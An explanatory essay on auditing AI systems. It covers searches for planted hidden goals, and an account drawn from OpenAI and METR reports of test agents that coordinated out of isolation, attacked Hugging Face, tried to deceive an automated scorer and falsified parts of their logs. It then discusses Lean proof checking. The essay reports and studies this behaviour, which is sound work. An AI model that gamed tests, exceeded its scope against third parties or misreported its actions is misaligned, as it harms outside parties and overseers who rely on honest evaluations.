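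In all three cases the auditors had something strange to explain. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. In the experiment where AI agents looked for a planted goal without access to the training data, Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA found it in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents without one. At 15 per cent, ten independent attempts would all miss the goal about one time in five. Repeated attempts with the same NLA are not independent, so the chance that all ten miss is probably higher.

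### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators soon knew a great deal about what the agents had done but disagreed about the motive, meaning the goal that best explains what the agents did and wrote.

The two main accounts of the incident are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote the second report with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Greenblatt (2026) also published a short summary under the same title, so Redwood's account is not a third investigation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report has 37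 pages and the joint report has 91.

The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit flaws in software. Each had to use one particular flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of success. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the specified flaw could not be used to obtain the flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

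Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task. They believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any flag they had not obtained as intended, so they did not simply submit the answers. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal answer keys. This fits the agents' situation, because they already had the flags but did not know how to get them accepted. OpenAI instead says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

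The two accounts may differ less than they appear to, because "solution" can mean the flag itself or a worked example of how to obtain it. An agent that already had the flag could still seek a worked example to make its own attempt look legitimate. The difference still matters for preventing another incident, because better protection for answer keys would do little to stop agents that are trying to find out how a scorer works.

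### Counting motives

METR's most direct evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. AI models read these agents' written reasoning and recorded every motive they found, so one agent could have several.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
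| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows hardly distinguish the two accounts, since nearly all the agents expressed both motives. METR relies more on a second count, in which the AI models picked one main motive for each agent. They picked the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. If 15 of those 60 belonged in the other group, the two motives would be equally common. METR says it did not have time to check the classifications carefully and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

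The agents' behaviour does not settle whether they were looking for solutions or for ways to fool the scorer, either. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents stuck on such tasks would have reason to look for both. According to METR, many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, which makes a search for solutions less likely. But one of the attack's main coordinators wrote that it might find earlier agents' hidden logs "for exact task", which is closer to OpenAI's account. OpenAI also reports that agents downloaded private files from a related test, which they could have wanted for solutions or for clues to how the scoring worked.

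Another leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software it had to attack, so that it could substitute an easier version. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, but its record ends shortly afterwards, so it may simply have stopped running. If it did lose interest, that would be good evidence that it wanted to interfere with the test.

Another possibility is that many agents joined because others did. Of the 533 agents that had exchanged messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. METR found that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." If so, the reasons in the table may resemble those given by people in Johansson's experiments, who fluently explained why they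 had chosen a face they had not in fact chosen.

To separate these motives, researchers could put new agents in a sealed copy of the test and give half of them the scorer's program code. If METR is right, the agents given the code should be much less interested in Hugging Face. If the agents mainly want solutions, the code should make less difference. If they mostly follow one another, the number of others taking part should matter more. METR could not run this experiment on the model responsible for about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it after the incident.

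### How far the investigators could trust their evidence

The agents' openness about cheating is a reason to take their reasoning seriously, because an agent hiding its motives would be unlikely to write down detailed plans to deceive the scorer. But the agents expressed both of the main motives, so their openness does not show which mattered more. METR also found that some agents had falsified small parts of the records of their actions, in at least 96 of about 1,300 records. All the cases it found were obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

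The records were too long for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent or so of the agents, to review them. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a harmful code change an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked for a second review, another copy of the model suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

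OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. METR looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July and did not assess how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI allowed it to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, so the report paraphrases others. METR says the report notes anything else OpenAI removed that was important to METR's conclusions. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

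Both reports found that agents tried to deceive the automated scorer but showed little sign of trying to deceive human reviewers. Their agreement offers limited reassurance because the reports were not fully independent. METR's work informed OpenAI's report, and METR used data that OpenAI had selected and interviewed OpenAI's researchers. The finding about human reviewers also depends on a search of the agents' reasoning that turned up little sign of such deception. It would be stronger evidence if the investigators had inserted a few records of agents plotting against human reviewers and measured how many the same search found.

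### What a proof checker confirms

In mathematics, a computer can check a complete argument without anyone having to judge why its author wrote it. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps and the basic assumptions, or axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

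If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to confirm that the author did not add a convenient axiom, and Lean can help by listing the axioms a proof uses. They also have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem the author claims to have proved. Lean cannot check this, because the original theorem is written in ordinary mathematical language.

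Take the twin prime conjecture, which holds that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, such as 11 and 13. A correct formal version is:

for every n, there is a p such that p > n **and** p and p + 2 are both prime.

Someone might instead write:

for every n, there is a p such that **if** p > n, **then** p and p + 2 are both prime.

The second version looks similar but has almost no content. In logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever the "if" part is false. Choosing p = n makes p > n false, so the whole statement is true for every n. Lean would correctly accept this one-line proof, but the proof has nothing to do with twin primes.

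One way to catch such a mistake is to write a claim that everyone knows is false in the same form:

| Claim | Stated with "and" | Stated with "if … then" |
|---|---|---|
| There are infinitely many twin primes | The conjecture itself | Provable by choosing p = n |
| There are infinitely many even primes | False, because 2 is the only one | Provable by choosing p = n |

A form that lets someone "prove" there are infinitely many even primes is wrong. Testing a form with this false claim serves the same purpose as giving an auditor a model with no hidden goal.

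Definitions can cause subtler problems. When Lean subtracts one natural number from another, it gives 0 if the true result would be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0. This convention is convenient, but a theorem that uses subtraction may not mean what a reader expects.

A recent claim about the Riemann hypothesis shows how the meaning of a result can depend on a definition. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a particular line. Anthropic says that an unreleased version of Claude raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros on that line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Because there are infinitely many zeros, mathematicians define this share by counting the zeros up to some height and letting the height grow. The claim should mean that the share eventually stays above any figure below 67.2 per cent. A formal statement that required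 the share to exceed those figures only at infinitely many heights would be weaker, because the share could keep falling below them in between. Someone who read only a summary of the result could not tell which version had been proved.

Mathematicians can check a formal statement by using it to prove simple consequences that the real theorem should have. They can also ask two people to write the statement separately, then use Lean to check that the two versions are equivalent. The second method resembles the sealed translations of the Assyrian inscription and has the same weakness, since both people may have learned the same mistake.

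### Checking machine-written proofs in bulk

Suppose an AI company publishes 700 mathematical manuscripts written by a model, some with Lean proofs and some with only an ordinary written argument. Readers could not count these as 700 established theorems, because both kinds of manuscript still need checking. If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, the main remaining questions are whether its axioms are acceptable and whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Otherwise, experts have to check the argument itself, and a convincing style does not help them find subtle gaps.

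Formal proofs can still save experts a lot of work. An expert might need one day to check a formal statement and its definitions but ten days to check a full proof by hand. If all 700 results had Lean proofs, one person could check the statements in about three working years, compared with about thirty for checking every proof by hand. The saving would be smaller if the formal statements depended on long chains of new definitions, which someone would also have to read.

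### Whether a checked result is enough

*Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) describes a thought experiment from an October 2026 talk by the mathematician Terence Tao. He used it to challenge the view that a correct result is what matters, whether or not anyone understands it. In the thought experiment, an AI system produces a cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a large clinical trial, but nobody understands how the system found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking the treatment. Critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would of course welcome it.

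Hullman thinks this reply misses the problem that the system might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. For example, if the trial judged success by the size of tumours on a scan, a drug could pass by making tumours harder to see. Such exploitation is plausible, because the agents in OpenAI's test spent days looking for ways to pass without doing what the test was meant to measure.

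Doctors have long prescribed drugs such as lithium without knowing exactly how they work, so not understanding a treatment isn't always a reason to refuse it. But nobody designed lithium to pass a trial, and a trial is weaker evidence when a capable system has searched for a drug that will pass it. A trial that measured how long patients lived would be harder to exploit and would answer part of Tao's worry even if nobody understood the drug.

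Hullman also argues that someone should be answerable for a scientific claim, meaning able to explain the basis for it and respond to challenges. She cites the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who has written about papers whose human authors seem unlikely to have the expertise to understand them. If such a paper is wrong, nobody can say what went wrong. Her opponents ask why this matters if someone has already verified the result.

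The opponents have a stronger case in mathematics than in medicine. Hullman accepts that correctness in mathematics can be separated cleanly from understanding. Anyone can rerun the checker, and a Lean proof cannot pass by exploiting an unusual group of patients, as a medical system might. But someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, and understanding the proof can help with that. A mathematician who followed the faulty proof about twin primes would notice that it uses no facts about primes and realize that something was wrong with the statement.
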